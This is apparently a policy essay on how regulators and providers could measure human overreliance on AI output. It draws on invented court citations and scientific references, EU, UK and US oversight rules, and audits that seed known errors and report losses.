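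An invented case in a filing is good evidence of unchecked reliance, because a search of a legal database would have shown that the case didn't exist. Lawyers risk fines, rejected briefs and damage to their careers, so skipping the search is usually overreliance, even allowing for the time and expense of checking. People who represent themselves are harder to judge, because many have no access to commercial databases and don't know that AI can invent cases. They made up about 60 percent of the American cases in June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

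The count does not show how common this overreliance is. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The number therefore depends on four things:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share of those the filer fails to correct × share of the rest that a court notices and writes about

Two invented court systems could produce the same count:

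| | Careful filers | Careless filers |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation (10%) | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that filers correct | 90% | 50% |
| Invented citations that reach the court | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cases that courts write about (half) | 500 | 500 |

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a detector of AI-written text on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from US federal courts. The share it flagged rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag some human writing and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. Shah and Levy answer the first objection well, since their detector made only one false identification in 800 checks of complaints from before the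 AI period, but they have no such answer about paraphrased text.

State courts may see more AI use. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of it in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Even a perfect detector of AI text would not measure how much lawyers rely on AI. It would miss a lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases and writes the brief herself, and it might flag one who does her own research and has the chatbot correct her grammar.

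It is even harder to estimate how many mistakes filers catch, because a corrected draft leaves no public record. Counts of the cases courts have written about also differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin had found 1,058 in the United States, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had marked 889 and 797, respectively. As UNC Law Library notes, these are all cases where someone was caught and the court reported it.

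### Are people checking more?

The database contains 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If Charlotin is right, people may be checking AI output no more than before, since an AI that invents half as many cases would halve the count even if nobody's habits changed.

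An experiment casts some doubt on that explanation. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early versions invented about 25 percent of their citations, the best version from 2024 invented 1.23 percent, and GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57 percent. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 12 percent chance of containing at least one invented case at the 2024 version's rate and a 49 percent chance at GPT-5.1's. The experiment did not test models newer than GPT-5.1, so those may still explain the fall in 2026.

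Cases found late could also make the fall look bigger than it is. The database had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the current total for earlier years. If those figures are grouped by decision date, Charlotin has found more than 200 older cases since December, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

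### Invented references in science

Researchers can estimate how common invented references are in scientific papers, because they can check every reference in a large collection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers to published work. Some references matched nothing even before ChatGPT, because of formatting problems or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase above that earlier level. They estimated that by August 2025, invented references made up 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, and 0.27 percent in a sample of journal articles.

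Researchers would need to know how often AI invents references to turn these figures into a measure of reliance. If AI invents 20 percent of the references it suggests, authors took about 2 percent of all the references on arXiv from AI without checking them (0.39/0.20), but if it invents only 2 percent, they took about 20 percent.

The people who checked the papers caught few of the errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of invented references got past arXiv's moderators. In a set of biology papers that later appeared in journals, 85.3 percent of the invented references remained after publication.

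### Who controls the data

Providers decide which figures to publish and how to calculate them. Anthropic released its data on careless approval while announcing a product change that the data supported. The experiment may well be sound, but outside researchers can't check such findings without access to the records.

One comparison in Anthropic's announcement shows why access to the underlying data matters. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. But the announcement does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If the system flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of automatic ones, it would have caught such harm in 0.063 percent of all manual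 sessions and 0.072 percent of all automatic ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

More data would not solve this problem. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, but those people had all chosen to use Claude Code. People who tried it and gave up may have relied on it very differently.

### What a log would need to record

To measure overreliance, a provider would have to add information that ordinary logs leave out.

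| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the user chose a setting or kept the default | Keeping a default may not reflect a decision |
| The same user's behaviour over time, under an anonymous code | Careful users may leave instead of changing |
| The user's own answer before seeing the AI's, in a random sample of cases | She may have agreed with the AI already |
| Whether the output was right | Accepting a right answer is not a mistake |
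| What the user opened, tested or edited before using it | Paul's checks would become visible |
| The cost of an error and of a check | Skipping a check can be sensible |

Coding is probably the easiest place to start, because automatic tests can reveal faulty code and project records show whether someone later reversed a change. To check contract summaries, a lawyer would have to compare a random sample with the originals.

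Checks outside the product are the hardest to record. A provider could ask volunteers to install an extension like the one Liu and colleagues used, but it would capture private and confidential work and miss a contract Paul had printed. Volunteers who know the extension is recording them may also check more than usual, which would make overreliance look rarer than it is.

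## How should regulators measure overreliance?

Regulators can measure overreliance by placing known errors in AI output, counting how many the staff catch, and estimating the harm from missed errors and needless corrections. The main EU and US rules on human oversight do not require this. They mostly require training, documents and a person with the power to overrule the system, none of which shows whether that person overrules it at the right times.

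### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes interpreting the output, overruling it and stopping the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware that people may follow the output automatically or too readily, which the article calls automation bias.

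A company could claim to meet that last requirement with a training slide and an on-screen warning, but people who know about a bias may still have it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a research review reporting that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even in experts.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watch list, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This requirement is about behaviour, but counting confirmations would not show how well it works. Suppose each checker misses 30 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 9 percent, but if the same convincing matches tend to fool both, with a correlation of 0.5 between their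 mistakes, both will miss 19.5 percent.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep its logs for at least six months. An inspector might be able to count overrides from those logs, but the article does not require anyone to test whether the overseers catch mistakes. Gan and Gan add that the Act does not specify how people stay competent once the AI does the routine work.

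These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

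That leaves about a year to settle what counts as evidence for the first group. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test oversight. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and record whether they detect and correct bad output. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can pass them. Experiments are expensive, and their results may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant.

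Some safety regulators already demand evidence of performance. According to Gan and Gan, American nuclear reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Aviation shows the problem with recommending a behaviour without measuring it. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later a government inspector found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often they did.

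### When a score becomes the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to a test of what people do. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly, with exceptions such as explicit consent. It is hard to tell when a decision is solely automated, because a person often signs it.

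The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had passed negative information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, whether the score was a decision therefore depended on a factual finding about the banks.

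The judgment makes behaviour legally relevant, but a refusal rate is weak evidence of how strongly a bank draws on a score, because the bank's loan officers might have refused the same applicants for other reasons. The judgment also concerns reliance whether or not it is excessive. A bank that always follows an excellent score draws on it strongly but may be making the best decisions available. Article 22 still matters to that bank's applicants because it can entitle them to an explanation and a human review.

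The wording of Article 22 seems less likely to change than before. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights group EDRi, EU member states left out a proposal to weaken it when they drafted a compromise on data protection reform.

*Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) explains that the UK has had its own rules on automated decisions since reforms took effect on 5 February 2026. The rules explicitly define a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers said the tools only supported decisions made by people, but the ICO reports frequent evidence in *Meaningful human involvement* that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

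In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but she only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked to reject each candidate. This employer would have passed a checklist about training. The ICO's approach is better because it is based on what the manager did, though it still doesn't measure how many good candidates she rejected.

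The ICO also publishes an audit toolkit. In *Human review*, it expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. It lists "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, only as an option to consider.

### American guidance on medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses automation bias when it decides which software counts as a medical device. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that this guidance replaced a version issued on 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022. Software that advises health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a device if it meets four criteria. Under the fourth, the maker must intend the software to let professionals review the basis for its recommendations,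 so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

The FDA recommends that makers describe the software's purpose, data, method and test results in plain language, and show what is unknown about the patient. In its view, software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion, because a doctor would probably have no time to review the reasoning. This is a sensible use of behavioural research, but a doctor with time to review a recommendation may still not do so, and the FDA asks mainly about the maker's intentions and the information provided. It says developers may need usability testing "in some cases". Such tests could measure how often doctors accept wrong recommendations, but the guidance does not require this, and its recommendations are not legally binding.

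### Define the decision and its payoffs

An audit of behaviour would fill these gaps. In the benefits office whose caseworkers accept 95 percent of an AI's recommendations to grant or refuse claims, an auditor would first record what the caseworkers decide, what they know when they decide, and how much harm each mistake does. The auditor must include claimants' losses, because a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may never feel the consequences.

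Suppose 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong, each wrong decision costs $500 in either direction, and an hour of a caseworker's time costs $30. A check that catches 70 percent of the errors then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.70 × $500 = $7 per file. The check is worth making if it takes less than 14 minutes, provided it doesn't also lead caseworkers to reject correct recommendations. Agreeing on these figures in advance prevents anyone from choosing a convenient definition of overreliance after seeing the results.

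### Record judgements without the AI

Next, the auditor picks a random subset of files, perhaps one in twenty, and has caseworkers record a decision before they see the AI's recommendation. They then see it and make the final decision as usual, so the claimant still gets whatever benefit the AI provides.

The auditor can use these first answers to work out the switch fraction behind the 95 percent. It is 50 percent if caseworkers initially agree with the AI in 90 percent of files, and 87.5 percent if they initially agree in 60 percent.

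Comparing final decisions in these files with those in the rest will show whether asking for a first answer has changed behaviour. If it has, the auditor should report this.

### Withhold or vary the advice

Caseworkers may put less effort into their first answers when they expect help from the AI, so those answers do not show what they would do if they knew no advice was coming. To measure that, the auditor can withhold the AI's recommendation entirely in another random group of files and compare the decisions.

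The same method would clarify whether a bank draws strongly on a credit score. Suppose loan officers refuse 95 percent of low-scoring applicants when they can see the score. If they refuse 90 percent of similar applicants without seeing it, the score changes about five decisions in a hundred; if they refuse 40 percent, it changes about 55. The CJEU did not require such a comparison, but a court or regulator could learn more from it than from the refusal rate.

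If withholding the advice would be risky, the auditor can instead vary it in borderline cases. For example, if the AI recommends refusal below a score of 600, the auditor could randomly assign a positive or negative recommendation to applicants who score between 595 and 605. Neither recommendation would be clearly wrong, and the difference in approval rates between the two groups would show how much the recommendation affects decisions. This method covers only cases near the cutoff, as did the comparison of bail decisions by Angelova and colleagues. The auditor can also vary how the system presents its advice, for example by showing the evidence first. Langer and colleagues suggest such experiments to find out which design best supports oversight.

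### Seed errors at a realistic rate

A seeded error is a known mistake that the auditor places in the AI's output to test whether caseworkers catch it. The benefits office would need seeded refusals of valid claims as well as approvals of invalid ones. In the ICO's recruitment example, a test that used only weak candidates with green ratings would miss the problem, because the manager read the green-rated applications. The test would need strong candidates with red ratings. The auditor should also remove some correct warnings, since the FDA's description of automation bias includes failing to act when the software gives no prompt.

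Seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed computer-chip designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6 percent) but only 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8 percent) in the same designs. One possible reason is that an artificial bug often changed a single visible symbol, while the real bugs, which other AI models had made, sat in code that looked right. The reviewers were models, so the result doesn't show how large the difference is for people. Still, auditors should copy mistakes the AI has made instead of inventing their own.

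Regulators should also check the answer key. In the same study, most models at first seemed to miss 30 to 50 percent of the bugs from one source, but all of those apparent misses came from three faulty test items. Similarly, if a seeded "error" is arguably correct, careful caseworkers who accept it would look negligent.

The rate at which the auditor adds errors matters because people have more reason to check the AI's work when it is wrong more often. If the AI is wrong in 2 percent of files and the auditor adds errors to another 2 percent, caseworkers encounter nearly twice as many mistakes as usual. Ines should start checking her contract summaries at an error rate of 2.5 percent, so the same increase would make it a mistake for her to skip checks she could sensibly skip before. Where possible, the auditor should add errors at a rate well below the AI's own and run the audit for longer.

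What people believe about the AI's error rate may matter as much as the rate itself. Lijo also reports an experiment on reviewing AI-drafted briefs. When the instructions gave the error rate as 3 percent instead of the true 30 percent, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none of 40 when the instructions gave the true rate. A wrong number reached the client in 22.5 percent of briefs when the stated rate was false, and in none when it was true. Reviewers who looked up a line that exposed the error always corrected it. The experiment was small and is weak evidence about experienced staff, but it suggests recording what caseworkers open as well as what they decide, and asking them how often they think the AI is wrong.

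### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the auditor expects caseworkers to miss about 30 percent of seeded errors and wants a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points. If all the results are independent, the number of errors needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² = 1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.05² ≈ 323

where *p* is the expected miss rate and *d* is the margin of error. But results from the same person are not independent. A careless caseworker misses many errors and a careful one misses few, so ten results from one person contain less information about caseworkers in general than one result each from ten people. To allow for this, the auditor multiplies the number by

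1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of seeded errors per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same person. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the auditor needs about 614 errors.

| Seeded errors per person | Seeded errors needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 323 | 323 |
| 5 | 452 | 91 |
| 10 | 614 | 62 |
| 20 | 936 | 47 |
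| 50 | 1,904 | 39 |

Giving each person more errors reduces the number of people needed, but never below 33 with these figures. If errors are seeded in 2 percent of files, 614 errors require 30,700 files. Sixty-two caseworkers who each handle 20 files a day would review them in about five weeks. At a seeding rate of 0.5 percent, they would need about 20 weeks.

Many offices have fewer than 62 caseworkers. If an office has twelve and the auditor only wants to know how those twelve perform, they are not a sample of a larger group, so the multiplier is unnecessary and about 27 errors each would be enough. If the rates of wrong refusals and wrong approvals must both be this precise, the auditor needs the full number of errors for each type.

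### Remove the errors before they do harm

The auditor must keep a list, outside the office's ordinary system, of every seeded error, and the system must hold back any decision on that list. If a caseworker approves a seeded refusal, the software should replace it with the original recommendation and send the file to somebody else before the claimant hears anything. It should also keep the false output out of performance statistics and any data that will train the AI.

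Delaying a decision by a day does little harm in most benefits cases. In emergency medicine, a delay or a single failed correction could kill someone, so auditors should use simulated patients or old cases. These are less realistic, and doctors may be more careful when they know they are in a simulation.

### Report losses as well as rates

A regulator who saw only how many seeded errors an office missed could reward the wrong office. Here are the results for two invented offices, each with 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and for an office that always follows the AI. They use the costs agreed at the start.

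| | Always follows the AI | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Override rate | 0% | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| Cost of wrong decisions | $10,000 | $18,000 | $7,000 |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Total | $10,000 | $19,500 | $7,500 |

Office A misses 30 percent of the errors and office B misses 60 percent, yet office A's decisions cost more than twice as much because it rejects so many good recommendations. Office A would do better if its staff followed the AI every time. Seeded errors alone would not reveal this, so the auditor also needs experts to decide the overridden files again without seeing what the AI or the caseworker chose.

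Office B does better but may still overrely on the AI. To find out, the auditor could give a random group of its caseworkers two extra minutes per file, which costs $1,000 per thousand files. If they catch six more errors per thousand files without rejecting more good recommendations, the extra time saves $3,000, so the office's overreliance costs it a net $2,000. If they catch only one more error, the extra time costs more than it saves, and office B is right not to spend it, despite its high miss rate.

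The auditor can also use the first answers to estimate how much of an office's loss comes from following the AI too often and how much comes from following it in the wrong cases. The first problem might call for more time or different incentives, and the second for better information about when the AI fails.

### Harm and deception

Claimants have not agreed to take part in a test, and caseworkers may resent being tricked. The auditor can reduce the risk to claimants by mixing in invented files, which affect no real person. Staff might recognise these, though, so the auditor may also need some real files, with the protections already described.

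The office should tell its caseworkers that seeded errors will appear, without telling them when. Many airports test security screeners similarly, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. Caseworkers who know about the test will probably check more than usual, so a short audit may underestimate how many errors they normally miss. If the office seeds errors permanently, the extra care becomes part of normal work and no longer distorts the measurement.

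Withholding advice raises a different ethical problem when the AI is known to improve decisions, because some claimants would get worse ones for the sake of the audit. It is fairer to record the decision-maker's first answer and then show the recommendation than to withhold it. If nobody yet knows whether the AI helps, neither group of claimants is at an obvious disadvantage.

### Staff who learn to spot the seeded errors

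If every seeded error involves an impossible date of birth, caseworkers will soon look at the date of birth and little else. They could then catch nearly all the seeded errors while missing most of the real ones. Auditors can regularly change the types of error they seed. They can also ask experienced people from another office to pick out the seeded errors from a mix of real and seeded ones. If those people do much better than chance, the seeded errors are too obvious.

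The danger is greatest when the auditor uses seeded errors to estimate how many real ones get through. Suppose caseworkers catch 70 percent of the seeded errors and find 14 real ones in 1,000 files. If real errors are equally easy to catch, there were 14/0.70 = 20 of them, and six got through. But if caseworkers catch only half of the real errors, there were 28, and 14 got through. Experts could check by reviewing 500 of the accepted files, but they would expect to find about three errors in the first case and seven in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the two cases apart with confidence.

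Comparing seeded errors with natural ones may be impossible when the AI is very accurate. Lijo had planned this comparison, but the AI that wrote the drafts made no natural errors in 140 briefs. Auditors should therefore describe the seeded errors they used when they report results, since those results provide little evidence about other kinds of mistake.

### Firms that aim at the target

A regulator might require each office to overrule at least 5 percent of recommendations. If an office received 1,000 recommendations and 20 were wrong, it would have to reject 50. Even if its caseworkers caught all 20 errors, they would also have to reject 30 correct recommendations. If each wrong decision costs $500, catching the errors would save $10,000, but rejecting the correct recommendations would cost $15,000. The office would meet the target but lose $5,000 more than if it had accepted every recommendation.

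A bank could try something similar after the SCHUFA judgment. By approving a few low-scoring applicants at random, it could claim that a low score no longer almost always leads to refusal, even though its officers still weren't considering applications themselves. A test that randomly withheld the score would be harder to manipulate, because the bank would have to make similar decisions with and without the score.

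A target for detecting seeded errors can also fail if it ignores false alarms. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, people with little skill flag 5 percent of correct work and detect 21.5 percent of errors. If they become more suspicious and flag 20 percent of correct work, they detect 50.6 percent of errors, though they are no better at telling good work from bad. In the benefits office, they would catch about ten errors per thousand files instead of four, but they would also flag 196 correct recommendations instead of 49.

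Regulators should therefore judge an office by its total losses and set no target for overrides. The auditor, not the firm, should choose the seeded errors and the dates. A firm could still influence the result through the loss it assigns to each kind of mistake, so the regulator should set those values, or at least report how the result changes under other reasonable ones.

### Cost and privacy

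Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the result is unclear. That would save money, but the recruitment employer in the ICO's case study could have clearly passed a checklist and so avoided the experiment. It would be safer to choose which organisations to test partly by how much harm their mistakes could do and partly at random.

If each seeded error takes half an hour to write and check, at $60 an hour, then 614 errors cost about $18,400. Overreliance on the scale of office B's would cost about $61,000 over the 30,700 files in such an audit, so the audit would be worth its price if it led to a remedy. This estimate of the audit's cost leaves out the expert reviews and the software, which could cost more than the seeded errors.

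Smaller firms could use a rougher test. With 50 seeded errors and a 30 percent miss rate, the interval for a fixed group of staff runs from about 17 to 43 percent. That is precise enough to show that the staff catch more than half of the errors, but not to rank the firm against a similar one. Firms that use the same product could also share the cost of writing the errors. Their results should stay separate, because one firm may give its staff ten minutes per file and another two.

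An audit that records which documents people open can easily be used to monitor individual employees. To measure an office, the auditor needs only a code for each person, the files they opened and their decisions, not names, screenshots or keystrokes. The auditor can delete the codes after the analysis. Managers should not see individual results. If caseworkers expect punishment for each missed error, their safest response is to reject anything slightly unusual, which harms claimants. Someone who repeatedly misses dangerous errors may need retraining, but a manager can't reliably identify that person from ten seeded errors.

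### What surveys are still good for

Surveys can help explain what an audit finds. If caseworkers miss 60 percent of seeded errors, the regulator needs to know whether they thought the AI was almost never wrong, had no time to check, or feared that a manager would object to overrides. Logs rarely show these reasons, but staff may give them honestly in an anonymous survey. Surveys are also the obvious way to find out whether claimants feel someone considered their case, which matters even when the decision was right.

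Survey questions can also predict behaviour better if researchers choose them by testing them against behaviour. Armin Falk and colleagues did this for economic preferences, such as willingness to take risks, patience and trust, in *The Preference Survey Module*. They had people make paid choices that measured these preferences and answer many survey questions, then kept the combinations of questions that best predicted the choices. They later used a similar set of questions to compare preferences across 76 countries, where paid experiments with everyone would have been far too expensive.

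A regulator could sponsor the same work for reliance on AI. For example, 300 caseworkers could answer 40 questions, including some about particular occasions, such as "In the last file where you accepted a refusal, which documents did you open?" They would then review files containing planted errors and earn a bonus for each correct decision. Even if none of the questions were related to behaviour, about two of the 40 would appear to predict it by chance at the usual 5 percent level, so the researchers should choose the best questions using half of the caseworkers and test them on the other half.

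Even good questions will show only modest correlations with measured behaviour. With ten seeded errors per person and a within-person correlation of 0.1, the behavioural measure has a reliability of only about 0.53. If the questions have a reliability of 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 with behaviour would appear as 0.34. That is too weak to judge an individual, but a large office's average score on the questions could help a regulator decide where to send auditors first.

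Validated questions about reliance would also go out of date sooner than those about patience or risk. A caseworker's answers may predict her behaviour with one product but not with its successor, or stop predicting it when her workload doubles. If a good score exempted an office from an audit, its staff would soon learn which answers to give. Researchers would need to retest the questions against seeded errors after each major change, and regulators should continue to audit some offices that score well.
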